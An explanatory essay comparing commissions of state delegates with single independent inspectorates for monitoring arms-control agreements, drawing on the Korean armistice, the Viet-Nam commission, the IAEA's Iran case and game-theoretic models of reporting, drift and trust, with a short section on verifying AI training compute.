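# Who should monitor an international agreement: commissions of state delegates or a single independent inspector

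## The two models and the three tests applied to them

International monitoring means checking whether states do what they promised in an agreement. Arms-control treaties and ceasefires often provide for it, because each party fears that another will cheat and wants to learn of cheating early enough to respond. States that set up a monitoring body have mostly chosen between two designs. The first is a commission of delegates, whose members take instructions from the governments that appointed them and decide by vote or consensus. The second is a single administrator, an official who runs inspections and signs reports on behalf of all parties but takes instructions from none of them. The official's standing staff form an independent inspectorate. The best-known example is the inspectorate of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not divert civilian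 nuclear material to weapons. States disagreed openly over the two designs in 1961, when the Soviet Union refused to accept a single administrator for a nuclear test ban.

### From the inspector's notebook to the verdict

The United Nations Command, which led the southern side's forces in the Korean War, asked on 12 October 1953 for an inspection of an airfield at Uiju in North Korea. The armistice had stopped the war eleven weeks earlier, and the Command had intelligence that the North had since brought in jet fighters in crates. The *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953) allowed new combat aircraft only as piece-for-piece replacements, and only through named ports of entry. The request went to the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, a commission of delegates from four states. The UN Command had nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and North Korea and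 China had nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia.

*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson 2006) describes how the commission handled the request. The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how anyone could have moved fighters in that way, argued that a side could reject a visit, and complained of a formal mistake in the request. The team that finally went saw the airfield but not its surroundings, and found no crates. The British minister Selwyn Lloyd told Parliament that the team did see many new combat aircraft (Hansard, *UN Commission North Korea Obstruction*). It was still unclear when the aircraft had arrived. The Swiss member asked the base commander for the aviation log, which might have settled the question, but did not get it. The Czechoslovak members then proposed a joint report stating that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland refused to sign,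 and no report was submitted.

Even if the report had been signed, only a second body, the Military Armistice Commission, could have declared a violation. It consisted of five officers from each side with no chairman, so the accused side's own officers helped judge the accusation. The Military Armistice Commission also could not take final action on a team's findings until the neutral commission had sent its evaluation, and the neutral commission could not send one if it was tied two against two. Jonsson relies here largely on a Swiss colonel and a former adviser to the UN Command, and Lloyd's government had troops under that command, so the Polish and Czechoslovak version of the visit is missing.

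A finding at Turquzabad, a site in Iran that the government had not declared as nuclear, took the other route. From 2019 on, IAEA inspectors visited Turquzabad and two other undeclared locations and found man-made uranium particles at each. Under Article XII.C of the agency's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who reports it to the 35-state Board of Governors, which decides whether non-compliance has occurred (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*). No delegate has to co-sign the report before it reaches the Board. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt 2009) adds that the report also passes through the deputy director general for safeguards.

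The agency asked Iran to explain the particles. In June 2025 the director general, Rafael Grossi, told the IAEA Board that Iran had either not answered or given answers that were not technically credible, and that it had tried to "sanitize the locations" (UN Geneva, *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying nuclear safeguards*, 2025). By then the Board had passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate, the first in June 2020. In November 2024 it asked for a full assessment, which Grossi delivered on 31 May 2025 (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Twelve days later the Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (Murphy, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*, 2025). Russia and China voted against. The finding came about six years after the first visits.

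If a single administrator had run the visit to Uiju, the report noting the missing log would have needed only one signature, and the quarrel over wording could not have stopped it. But nobody would have known any more about when the aircraft arrived. The choice of model changes what inspectors can report, but does little by itself to get them records that the host withholds. The single signature also has a drawback, because much then depends on one office. Carnegie Endowment (2011) points to the Board's rules of procedure, which largely let the director general decide whether to report a matter at all.

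### Four choices inside each label

Each label combines four choices that states can make separately: who inspects, who writes the report, who declares a violation, and who hires and pays the staff. Two commissions of delegates from the same decade differ on who writes the report. In Korea an inspection team reported as a whole, and a report from a lone member counted as "information only". The *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954) created a commission of Canada, India and Poland whose teams had to forward each member's conclusions when they disagreed. The commission decided most matters by majority, but it needed unanimity where a violation might restart the war. If it could not agree unanimously, it had to send a majority report and one or more minority reports to the states of the Geneva Conference, which had negotiated the agreement. This produces a split report,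 in which members of a commission record opposed findings on the same facts. A government that receives a split report at least learns what the members disagree about. In the Uiju case, nobody learned this officially.

Independent inspectorates also combine the two models. *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* (Findlay, 2020) compares the IAEA with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the organisation for the nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force. In all three, professional staff gather and analyse the evidence, while a board of states judges compliance.

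| Body | Who inspects | Who writes the report | Who declares a violation | Who hires and pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral commission, Korea, 1953 | Officers of four states, two from each side's list | The team as a whole, then the commission | Ten officers, five from each side | The four governments appoint; the two sides split the costs |
| International Commission, Viet-Nam, 1954 | Officers of Canada, India and Poland in equal numbers | The team, or each member separately | The commission, by majority or unanimously | The three governments appoint; the two parties split the costs |
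| IAEA | Agency staff | The director general | A board of 35 states | The director general hires; member states pay |
| OPCW | Secretariat staff | The secretariat | A council of 41 states | The director-general hires; member states pay |
| Joint Observer Teams, Korea, 1953 | Officers of the two sides in equal numbers | The team | Ten officers, five from each side | Each side appoints its own; the two sides split the costs |

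State delegates therefore have the power to declare a violation in every row of the table. Comparing the two models means comparing how evidence reaches those delegates and whom the people who gather it work for.

The last row comes close to a third arrangement, party-on-party inspection, in which officials of one party inspect another directly. The Joint Observer Teams worked in the demilitarised zone. Either side's senior officer could send out up to half of the available teams without a vote, so the deadlock that delayed the visit to Uiju could not arise. In pure party-on-party inspection, each government receives its own inspectors' notes and draws its own conclusions. This suits two well-equipped rivals but offers much less to a state that has no inspectors of its own.

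Who may order an inspection matters as much as who carries it out. A challenge inspection is made at short notice because one party suspects another. Findlay explains that at the OPCW it goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, whereas the test-ban treaty requires a vote in favour before inspectors can start. The IAEA's director general can seek the equivalent without asking the Board. States accept such inspections more easily with managed access, rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Under a simple version in the Korean armistice, inspectors could check whether aircraft were coming in but had no right to examine secret designs.

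The fourth choice is how to hire and pay staff, and here independence is often only partial. IAEA and OPCW staff swear to serve the organisation, not their home country. But both bodies also use secondment, in which a government lends them an employee and often keeps paying the salary. Findlay warns that these "cost-free experts" expose an organisation to the charge that the lender is buying influence. Governments can also remove an organisation's head, as they did with the OPCW's director-general José Bustani in 2002.

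### What would count as evidence

Reporting quality is how often a monitoring body's reports identify real violations, avoid false alarms, arrive in time and plainly describe what inspectors found. The detection rate, D, is the share of real violations that the body reports as violations. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of compliant cases that it wrongly reports as violations. Both rates are necessary because a body that alleged a violation in every case would have a perfect detection rate. The odds of a violation after a report alleging one are the odds before it multiplied by D/F, so the two rates together determine how much the report should change a reader's estimate. If a government puts the chance of a violation at 10 percent and the body detects 80 percent of violations, such a report raises that chance to about 47 percent when the false-alarm rate is 10 percent, and to about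 90 percent when it is 1 percent.

Measuring either rate requires an independent source for the truth. This sometimes comes from defectors, a second inspection, or archives decades later. It can also come from national technical means, the satellites, sensors and intelligence that a state uses to watch another on its own. Uiju cannot be counted because the date the aircraft arrived is still disputed, but the case does count against the commission on plain reporting. Agreement between an inspection and the host's declaration proves little. At Manpo, on North Korea's border, the neutral teams had to give two hours' notice and checked about four trains a week, and Jonsson's Swiss source recalls that the results always matched the North's figures precisely.

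Bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency's conduct moves away from what the states that created it intended. The evidence for it is a gap between mandate and conduct that the states did not consent to. Findlay observes that mandates rarely shrink and that member states regard "mission creep" as especially insidious. But growth that most members accept is not drift. The IAEA, for example, took on more work in nuclear safety after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima with the agreement or acquiescence of most members. An agency can also drift towards timidity. The IAEA's statute contains inspection powers that come close to "anytime, anywhere", but as of 2020 the agency had never used them. The concept fits a commission of delegates less well, because its members do what their governments tell them. When such a commission stops inspecting, the cause is usually a member government, so the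 failure belongs under reporting quality.

Trust between the parties is the hardest of the three to observe. What states say about inspectors is poor evidence of it, because accused states routinely attack them. When Hans Blix headed the IAEA, Iraq criticized him for being too hard and the United States for being too soft. Findlay suggests that he may have struck the right balance, but criticism from two states with opposite interests doesn't show much about who was right. Better evidence is whether the parties keep admitting inspectors, accept findings against themselves or their allies, and refrain from arming. Korea did badly by that measure, as the UN Command cancelled the armistice's provisions on supervision in 1956 and its ban on new weapons in 1957. Even so, Jonsson finds that both North and South then wanted the neutral commission to stay, and he credits it with helping to secure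 the peace, so it seems to have been of some use to both sides even though it failed as an inspector.

### Training compute as a thing to monitor

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, used to train an AI model. It is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed in use and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of capacity for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives several reasons for monitoring training compute. The most capable models need very large amounts of it, and those amounts have doubled about every six months over the past decade. The chips sit in big data centres that are hard to hide, they can't be copied as data or an algorithm can, and one company, TSMC,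 makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. An inspector who counts chips and meters power can estimate the most computing a site could have done, but it is much harder to tell what the site actually computed, and a developer can also rent capacity in another country. Hardware that attests to its own use might help, but the Board reports that expert estimates of what this would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The Board considers such hardware especially attractive where the parties can't find an auditor they all trust, a problem that commissions and single administrators are both meant to solve.

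### Why the two records are hard to compare

States choose the model to fit the agreement, so a model's record depends partly on the cases it was used for. According to a former UN Command adviser whom Jonsson cites, North Korea and China proposed the neutral commission in Korea in place of inspection by the two sides themselves. The commission began work between armies that had just stopped fighting, in a country that let its teams see almost nothing. The IAEA mostly inspects states that joined a treaty in peacetime and have nothing to hide. If commissions turn out to miss more violations, part of the difference comes from the model and part from the cases, and counting missed violations cannot show how much comes from each.

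The bias could be worse if a government expects to cheat, because it then has reason to prefer a body it can block. Such a government would want the commission to deadlock and might never have let an independent inspector in. In that case, the realistic alternative to a weak commission was no inspection at all. Negotiating records can sometimes reveal which motive was at work. Statistical methods can do little to correct the bias because, as Findlay puts it, the "universe of cases is tiny": three standing organisations for weapons of mass destruction and a handful of temporary missions. Countries that both kinds of body have inspected allow a closer comparison, though conditions change between inspections. Researchers can remove the selection problem by assigning the models at random in an experiment, but the participants have no weapons programme to lose.

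## What theory predicts about reports, drift and trust

Suppose a monitoring body examines 1,000 cases, and the inspected state has broken the agreement in 100 of them. At the rates used earlier, a single honest inspector detects 80 percent of violations and raises false alarms in 10 percent of the other cases. The inspector therefore reports 80 real violations and 90 that never happened, so only 47 percent of the reported violations are real.

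Suppose a commission of three delegates replaces the inspector. Each delegate is honest, has the same skill as the inspector and makes mistakes independently of the other two. If the commission decides by majority, it reports a violation whenever at least two delegates see one. That happens in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 89.6 percent of real violations and in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent of compliant cases, so a reported violation is real 78 percent of the time. Both rates are better than the single inspector's. If the commission must be unanimous, it raises a false alarm only when all three delegates make the same mistake, which happens in 0.1 percent of compliant cases. A reported violation is then real 98 percent of the time, but the commission detects only 0.8³, or 51.2 percent, of violations.

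These results assume that the delegates are honest. Suppose instead that one delegate always protects the inspected state, another always accuses it, and the third is neutral and honest. Under majority rule, the votes of the protector and the accuser cancel out, so the neutral delegate decides every case and the commission's rates are that delegate's own 80 and 10 percent. Under unanimity, the protector blocks every report, so the commission detects nothing.

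A single inspector can also fail by being "captured", which means that the inspected state has used bribes, threats or favours to make sure they never report a violation. If the chance of capture is 25 percent, the detection rate falls from 80 percent to 60 percent (0.75 × 80).

| Monitoring body | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a reported violation is real | Chance of a violation when the body reports none |
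|---|---|---|---|---|
| One honest inspector | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Three honest delegates, majority | 89.6% | 2.8% | 78% | 1.2% |
| Three honest delegates, unanimity | 51.2% | 0.1% | 98% | 5.1% |
| Protector, accuser and neutral, majority | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Protector, accuser and neutral, unanimity | 0% | 0% | No reports | 10% |
| One inspector with a 25% chance of capture | 60% | 7.5% | 47% | 4.6% |

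If the inspected state may have captured the inspector, an accusation is just as likely to be true as before, since the detection and false alarm rates fall in the same proportion. But a violation is now almost twice as likely after a clean report as it was with an honest inspector. An accusing state might also capture the inspector. If there is a 25 percent chance that it has, and a captured inspector reports a violation every time, detection rises to 85 percent but false alarms rise to 32.5 percent. Only 23 percent of reported violations are then real.

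A commission gives limited protection against capture. In the divided commission under majority rule, whoever captures the neutral delegate controls the result. Even if all three delegates are honest unless captured, and the inspected state has an independent 25 percent chance of capturing each one, a majority detects only about 65 percent of violations, compared with 60 percent for the lone inspector.

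The advantage of three honest delegates also shrinks if they make the same mistakes. They usually travel together and see what the host lets them see, so they would all miss a well-hidden missile. If they share one judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, majority rule detects 84.8 percent of violations with a false alarm rate of 6.4 percent, and about 60 percent of reported violations are real. A single administrator can get the same advantage by sending three inspectors to a site and taking the majority of their findings.

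The arithmetic assumes that delegates vote for what they saw. Under unanimity, however, a delegate's vote changes the outcome only if the other two vote to report. A delegate who saw no violation could therefore reason that, if their vote matters, two competent colleagues did see one. With the numbers used here, the chance of a violation would then be about 61 percent, so an honest delegate might vote to report against their own observation. If delegates reason like this, unanimity prevents fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

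The worst result in the table, zero detection, comes from requiring a joint text. If the divided commission instead reports each member's finding separately, a reader who knows the members' loyalties can ignore the protector and the accuser and recover the neutral member's 80 and 10 percent. Some real commissions with unanimity rules have allowed separate findings, and others have not.

### What an inspector with a stake will report

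The delegates in the example follow fixed habits. Game theorists instead ask what a well-informed inspector would choose to report, given what the inspector wants to happen next. Their basic tool is a model of "cheap talk", communication that has no direct consequences for the sender and matters only if it changes what the listener does. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) describes the central result of such models, which is that communication succeeds only if speaker and listener have some interest in common, or at least no conflict of interest. A stranger asked for the time has no reason to lie, but an inspector has one if the inspector wants a tougher or softer response than the government reading the report wants.

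Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the standard version in 1982, and it can easily be adapted to inspections. In the adapted version, the seriousness of a breach is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the inspector knows it. The government wants a response that matches the number, while the inspector wants one that is 0.1 stronger. If the government took reports literally, the inspector would report 0.6 for a breach of 0.5. The government would learn to subtract the difference, the inspector would add more, and exact figures would soon be uninformative.

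The inspector can still credibly report whether the breach is below or above 0.3. The government then responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An inspector who sees exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and an inspector who sees any other value does best by naming the correct range. A mild bias therefore reduces a precise measurement to one of two possible reports. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the government learns nothing from the inspector.

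The result applies only to claims that nobody can check, so the model fits badly when an inspector brings back evidence such as a uranium particle or a photograph. It fits better when reports depend on judgement, for example about whether a state's explanation is believable or whether a missing record is suspicious.

An international inspector also reports to several governments at once, and they have to agree on a response. *A Servant of Two Masters* (Johns 2007) presents a cheap-talk model of this situation. A bureaucrat knows how different policies would turn out and sends public messages about it to two policymakers, who then bargain over what to do. In the model, the policymakers do best with a moderate bureaucrat when both are bound by the outcome, but a biased one can be the best choice when at least one policymaker can abandon the bargaining and act alone.

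The theory of cheap talk suggests why this might be so. A bureaucrat tells the truth when honest information leads to a policy the bureaucrat likes. If both sides are bound, the bargain tends to fall between them, which suits a moderate. If one side can walk out, the others must offer it enough to stay, so the bargain moves towards that side, and a bureaucrat who leans the same way may have less reason to distort the facts. Johns illustrates her findings with the UN weapons inspections in Iraq from 1991 to 2003. Because states can leave most arms-control agreements, and some can act on their own against a violator, her result weakens the common assumption that the best single administrator must be the most neutral one. But it assumes exactly two policymakers, and the board that receives a real inspector's report may have dozens of members.

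A commission of delegates gives the reader several biased informants instead of one. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the truth and want to pull the decision their own way. A single expert withholds a good deal. Adding a second doesn't help if both lean in the same direction, but it always helps if they lean in opposite directions, because an expert who exaggerates can then be corrected by one who gains from doing so. One round of advice still doesn't bring out the whole truth, but a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may.

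This is the best theoretical case for filling a commission with rivals, but it depends on conditions that a commission often lacks. The experts know everything, whereas delegates may have seen only the part of an airfield that the host chose to show. The experts also only advise someone else, who decides. If rivals must agree on a text before anyone else hears from them, the decision maker may never hear their disagreements. The result therefore supports allowing split reports far more than it supports requiring unanimity.

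Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, reached a related conclusion by asking who will make the effort to find evidence. Their argument starts from the fact that an employer often can't see how hard an investigator has searched and can only reward the investigator according to the decision that follows. Suppose there are two possible searches, one for evidence that justifies new sanctions and one for evidence that justifies lifting existing ones, and each succeeds 30 percent of the time. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out and nothing changes.

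If each search succeeds 30 percent of the time, a lone investigator who earns a bonus whenever the evidence changes policy has a 30 percent chance of earning it with one search and a 42 percent chance with two. The second search adds only 12 percentage points because it sometimes undoes the first. An advocate who earns a bonus only when their own side wins gains 21 points by searching, assuming the other advocate searches too. If searches succeed 60 percent of the time, a second search lowers the lone investigator's chance of a bonus from 60 to 48 percent, so no bonus of this kind could make it worthwhile, while an advocate still gains 24 points by searching.

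Two delegates from opposed governments closely resemble these advocates. Each works hard for one side, so together they might find more evidence than a neutral investigator who gains little from finding evidence that points both ways. But the argument requires a separate judge and evidence that an advocate can hide but not invent. A delegate with a veto can block a decision without any evidence. The two delegates also seldom search on equal terms, since the host helps the friendly one and obstructs the hostile one. And an inspector whose pay and career don't depend on the resulting decision has different incentives from the model's lone investigator.

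Removing a delegate who always protects the inspected state may not improve a commission. Patty (2013), in *A Theory of Cabinet-Making*, models groups whose members make their own decisions and shows that adding a member who doesn't report truthfully can improve what the group learns, because membership affects which messages between the others are credible. This roughly describes states that each decide separately how to react to a report, but not a body that can act only on a joint finding.

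### Drift and the states that have to correct it

Even an inspector with no stake in the dispute may not do what the states wanted. Principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study employers and employees, deals with this problem. The principal hands over a task and the agent carries it out. *Delegation under anarchy*, a 2006 chapter by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, applies the theory to international organisations. It defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can take back. It divides unwanted conduct into "shirking", in which the agent makes too little effort, and "slippage", in which the agent moves policy towards its own preferences. Bureaucratic drift can take either form.

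States see an inspector's report but not how carefully the inspector looked, and this hidden action makes shirking possible. If states reward accuracy alone, they can end up rewarding an inspector who does no work more than one who works hard. In the opening example, an inspector who checks nothing and declares every case compliant is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases. A hard-working inspector who catches 80 violations and correctly clears 810 compliant cases is right in 890.

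Principals try to limit drift before the agent starts work by choosing suitable staff, writing detailed rules, fixing the budget and requiring regular reports. Rules narrow the agent's discretion, which Hawkins and colleagues define as the freedom a principal grants when it names a goal but not the steps towards it. They distinguish discretion from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains once the principal's controls are in place. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. In their example, the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose sites and methods but had little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for specific results.

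States can also check the agent afterwards through audits, budget cuts or dismissal, or they can wait for somebody to complain. Waiting for complaints takes little effort, but in inspection work they come mainly from falsely accused states, which protest at once. Nobody protests about a missed violation unless another source reveals it, perhaps a defector or a state's own satellites. An agency that wants to avoid disputes will therefore worry more about false alarms than about missed violations. This would tend to make it timid, which is the kind of drift that outsiders find hardest to notice. Controls also take money and time, which Hawkins and colleagues count as part of the loss from delegating.

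An inspectorate usually answers to a collective principal, a group of states that must agree before they can instruct or correct it. For example, three states might prefer inspections with an intrusiveness of 2, 5 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. They have settled on 5, and all three must approve any new instruction. If the inspectors drift up to 8, the state that prefers 9 will block a return to 5, because 8 is closer to what it wants. If they drift down to 3, the state that prefers 2 will block a return for the same reason. All three states will agree to a correction only if the inspectors go below 2 or above 9.

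The same disagreement makes the inspectors hard to capture through official channels. The state that prefers 9 can't order them to move up to 8 because the other two refuse. Michael Tierney, a political scientist, has made a similar argument about the inspectors in Iraq. An agent that states can easily correct is therefore also easier for a united bloc to control.

Under majority rule, the states can vote to restore 5 whenever the inspectors drift, because two of the three always prefer it to the new level. But a powerful state that wants a different level needs to win over only one other government, instead of both as under unanimity. Governments do use their power over an agency's head, as they did when they removed José Bustani from the chemical weapons organisation.

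This reasoning assumes that the states can see what the inspectors are doing and that they disagree along a single dimension. It also covers only formal instructions. Hawkins and colleagues point out that outsiders may bypass the principals and try to influence an agent directly. A member state could do the same by lending staff, offering intelligence or promising the administrator a better job, none of which needs a vote. Such influence may even be easier when the board is divided, because its members will struggle to agree that anything improper has happened.

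They also expect states to delegate less readily the more their preferences differ. This complicates any comparison of the two models, because the states that disagree most are the least likely to create an independent inspectorate, even though their inspectors would be the safest from both correction and formal capture.

Principal-agent theory doesn't specify what the agent wants, so researchers have to supply the motives themselves, as Ege (2020) stresses in *What International Bureaucrats (Really) Want*. They can draw on the economist Anthony Downs's older account of "climbers", officials who seek more power and prestige, and "conservers", who protect what they already have. A climber in charge of inspections might expand the mandate, while a conserver might avoid inspecting a powerful member state.

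Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in 1999 that the ordinary culture of a bureaucracy, and not only selfishness, can lead it away from its purpose. Ege lists the five "pathologies" they identified. The first is "the irrationality of rationalization", in which procedures become goals, as when an inspectorate completes its quota of visits even if inspectors can no longer find anything. Universalism means applying one approach to places that differ, such as using the same checklist for a country with one reactor and a country with fifty. In the normalisation of deviance, an exception tolerated once becomes routine, as when inspectors accept a short delay at a gate and the host learns to rely on it. Organisational insulation leaves staff with little information about whether their work succeeds, which is especially dangerous for inspectors because the violations they miss stay hidden.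 Cultural contestation arises when parts of an organisation hold different ideas of its purpose, for instance when technical staff want to publish an anomaly and diplomatic staff want to keep the host talking.

The theory predicts these dangers but gives little indication of how common they are. Ege reviewed 39 journal articles on international bureaucracies from 2015 to 2019 and found that most portray the staff as behaving responsibly and as less self-centred than economic theories of bureaucracy suggest. This is mildly reassuring about independent inspectorates, but the review counts how researchers describe officials rather than directly measuring conduct. It also covers international organisations of every kind, few of which have to accuse a member state of secretly building weapons.

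### Delegates and their capitals

Delegates follow their governments' instructions, so they have less room to drift than a single inspector. Each has one principal, the government at home, and hidden action is a smaller problem because other officials in that government can question the delegate directly. This arrangement suits the government, but the other parties to the agreement may get nothing from it, because a delegate who suppresses evidence against an ally is doing what the government wants.

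Tighter control can therefore have opposite effects in the two models. Reports should improve when a board supervises an independent inspectorate more closely, provided the board as a whole wants violations found. When a government supervises its delegate more closely, the delegate's reports serve that government's interests more, which helps the agreement only if the government wants the truth known.

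Delegates from governments with no strong interest in the dispute don't automatically protect or accuse anyone, but they may not work very hard either. A careful search brings them discomfort and quarrels with the host, while all the parties share the benefit, so each delegate gains by leaving the difficult work to the others. Economists call this free riding. A neutral government may also have trade or good relations to lose by signing an accusation. The honest neutral in the opening example is therefore a demanding assumption, because that delegate has to be honest, skilled and willing to annoy people on behalf of an agreement between other states.

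One advantage of delegates is that a government that wants to expose a violation can tell its delegate where to look, using what its satellites and spies have found. A single inspector can receive such tips too, but must ask whether the sender is trying to steer the inspection. In a commission, everybody already knows which government each delegate works for. This open bias is easier to correct for than the bias of an inspector whom a government secretly influences, provided that readers can see each member's finding.

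### Whom a suspicious state believes

An accurate report can still fail to persuade. Kydd studied this problem in mediation, using two attempts to convince one side that the other would fight. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told Argentina's rulers that Britain would go to war over the Falkland Islands. His message was true, but General Galtieri replied that the British wouldn't fight. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing campaign against Serbia. Russian officials had warned that a ground invasion was a serious possibility, and Slobodan Milošević accepted NATO's terms.

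Kydd attributes the difference to what each mediator wanted. Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to issue his warning even if it were false. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so its advice to give way was more convincing. Kydd also mentions an opposing account, in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and the threat of invasion didn't matter much, so it is disputed whether Kosovo illustrates his argument.

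Even a neutral mediator, who cares only about avoiding war, has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight, because frightened parties make concessions. Kydd (2002) gives a numerical example in a working paper with the same title. State 1 holds 60 percent of what is in dispute and doesn't know whether State 2 would fight for more. The mediator has a hint about whether State 2 would fight, and the hint is right 60 percent of the time.

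Suppose the hint is that State 2 is unlikely to fight. If the mediator passes it on and State 1 believes it, State 1 demands to keep 50 percent, and the model gives a 20 percent chance of war. If the mediator lies and says State 2 will probably fight, State 1 demands only about 42 percent, and the chance of war falls to about 3 percent. A mediator who wants only peace will therefore lie. State 1 knows this, so it ignores the warning even when it is true.

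The mediator tells the truth only if it cares enough about State 1's share to accept some extra risk of war. In this example, its concern for that share must be between roughly 0.8 and 1.4 times State 1's own. A mediator that cares less lies to keep the peace, and one that cares more becomes, in Kydd's phrase, "more royalist than the king" and encourages State 1 to demand too much.

Inspectors mostly report on compliance rather than willingness to fight, but they face a similar temptation. An administrator who mainly wants to prevent a war may think it safest to declare the suspected state compliant. A suspicious government will therefore discount a clean report from that administrator, but it should take an accusation very seriously, because the accusation goes against what the administrator wanted.

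Delegates therefore have a use that the voting example does not show. Suppose that a delegate from an ally of the inspected state reports a violation only when the evidence is overwhelming, which happens in 30 percent of cases with a violation and 0.5 percent of cases without one. If violations occur in 10 percent of cases, such a report is correct 87 percent of the time, far more often than one from the honest neutral. A clean report signed by the accuser's own delegate is persuasive for the same reason. A commission's rare agreements may therefore build more trust than a single administrator's routine findings. But this requires delegates who are free to depart from their government's preferred line, unlike the protector in the opening example.

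The conclusion about neutral mediators also rests on the strong assumptions that they don't value honesty for its own sake, that nobody can check what they say, and that they don't think about their credibility in future disputes. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) reaches a different conclusion for a different problem, in which the mediator has to help build trust between two parties so that both cooperate. In a single round, this works if the mediator cares about the issue, has a moderate position on it and would not lose too much from conflict. A mediator who cares only about cooperation fails, as does one who favours either side.

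Kydd adds that wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias or indifference. This helps the standing inspectorate most, because it reports on many countries year after year, and one exposed lie would damage trust in every later report. Delegates on a temporary commission have less shared reputation to protect, and their careers depend on their reputation at home.

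### Access that reassures and exposes

Inspectors can report only on what the host lets them see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a state might refuse access even if it has nothing to hide. In their model, State B could arm secretly and State A wants to stop it. A can offer B a better settlement for not arming, and withdraw the offer if it catches B cheating. Both would be better off with a deal, since arming and responding to it are expensive.

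The deal holds only if B expects cheating not to pay. In simplified notation, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt in that period. S is the surplus that the deal creates, all of which A could use to reward B. G is what B gains from being newly armed, compared with facing punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt. δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is what B stands to lose if A detects the attempt or the new weapons are discovered, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

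With δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.09, monitoring has to catch at least 31 percent of secret arming attempts if arming has a 20 percent chance of success per period. If B is skilled enough to succeed 40 percent of the time and nothing else changes, monitoring has to catch at least 92 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is higher for a state with an advanced nuclear industry than for one without, and higher for a total ban on nuclear weapons than for a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none.

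Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, some level of imperfect monitoring would always be good enough. They conclude that the fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare. But inspections also reveal other things. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles learns where its defences are weak. If A learns too much, attacking B or building up its own forces can become more attractive than keeping the deal. Access must therefore stay low enough to be safe for B, which is the security requirement. Suppose inspections become too dangerous once they can catch more than 60 percent of attempts to cheat. A deal is then possible in the example where monitoring has to catch 31 percent, but no level of access satisfies both states in the example where it has to catch 92 percent.

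The severity of this trade-off depends partly on the activity. Plants that produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, are few, large and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without entering military bases. Turning the material into weapons is quick, needs little space and could happen at many military bases, so a ban on that step would require much more intrusive inspections. The inspected state also matters, because inspections expose less in a country with a free press and privately owned plants than in a secretive one whose army runs the plants. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) later extended the idea to technologies with both civilian and military uses. Detecting violations requires more intrusive inspections when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and inspections expose more when the technology is widely used across the economy and the armed forces.

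Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad limits on arms would have required because they might have revealed its military weaknesses. Limits on large warships succeeded because states could check them through espionage. Most agreements between the superpowers in the Cold War covered weapons that each could monitor from outside. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of the 1990s even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared American efforts to overthrow its government. The arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem arose in important places, but it may not have caused all of that spending. Governments that don't want limits also have reason to cite espionage as an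 excuse.

The model assumes that inspections cost nothing and that inspectors miss violations but never raise false alarms. It also has no separate monitoring body, and A benefits directly from whatever monitoring reveals. The lack of a separate body matters most for choosing between the two designs. When the parties inspect each other, the inspecting state learns everything its officers see. A commission with a delegate from A or one of its allies isn't much safer for B, because delegates report to their capitals. An independent inspectorate could in principle do better by telling A only whether B has complied. Access could then become more intrusive without helping A in a war, provided that the inspectorate keeps everything else secret. Coe and Vaynman warn that inspectors may include spies. Staff on loan from A's government would also bring back the danger of B's secrets reaching A.

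There is theoretical support for a third party withholding some information. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, showed that a mediator who can only make recommendations may prevent conflict as effectively as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions. The mediator does this partly by making recommendations that don't reveal to a strong party that its opponent is weak.

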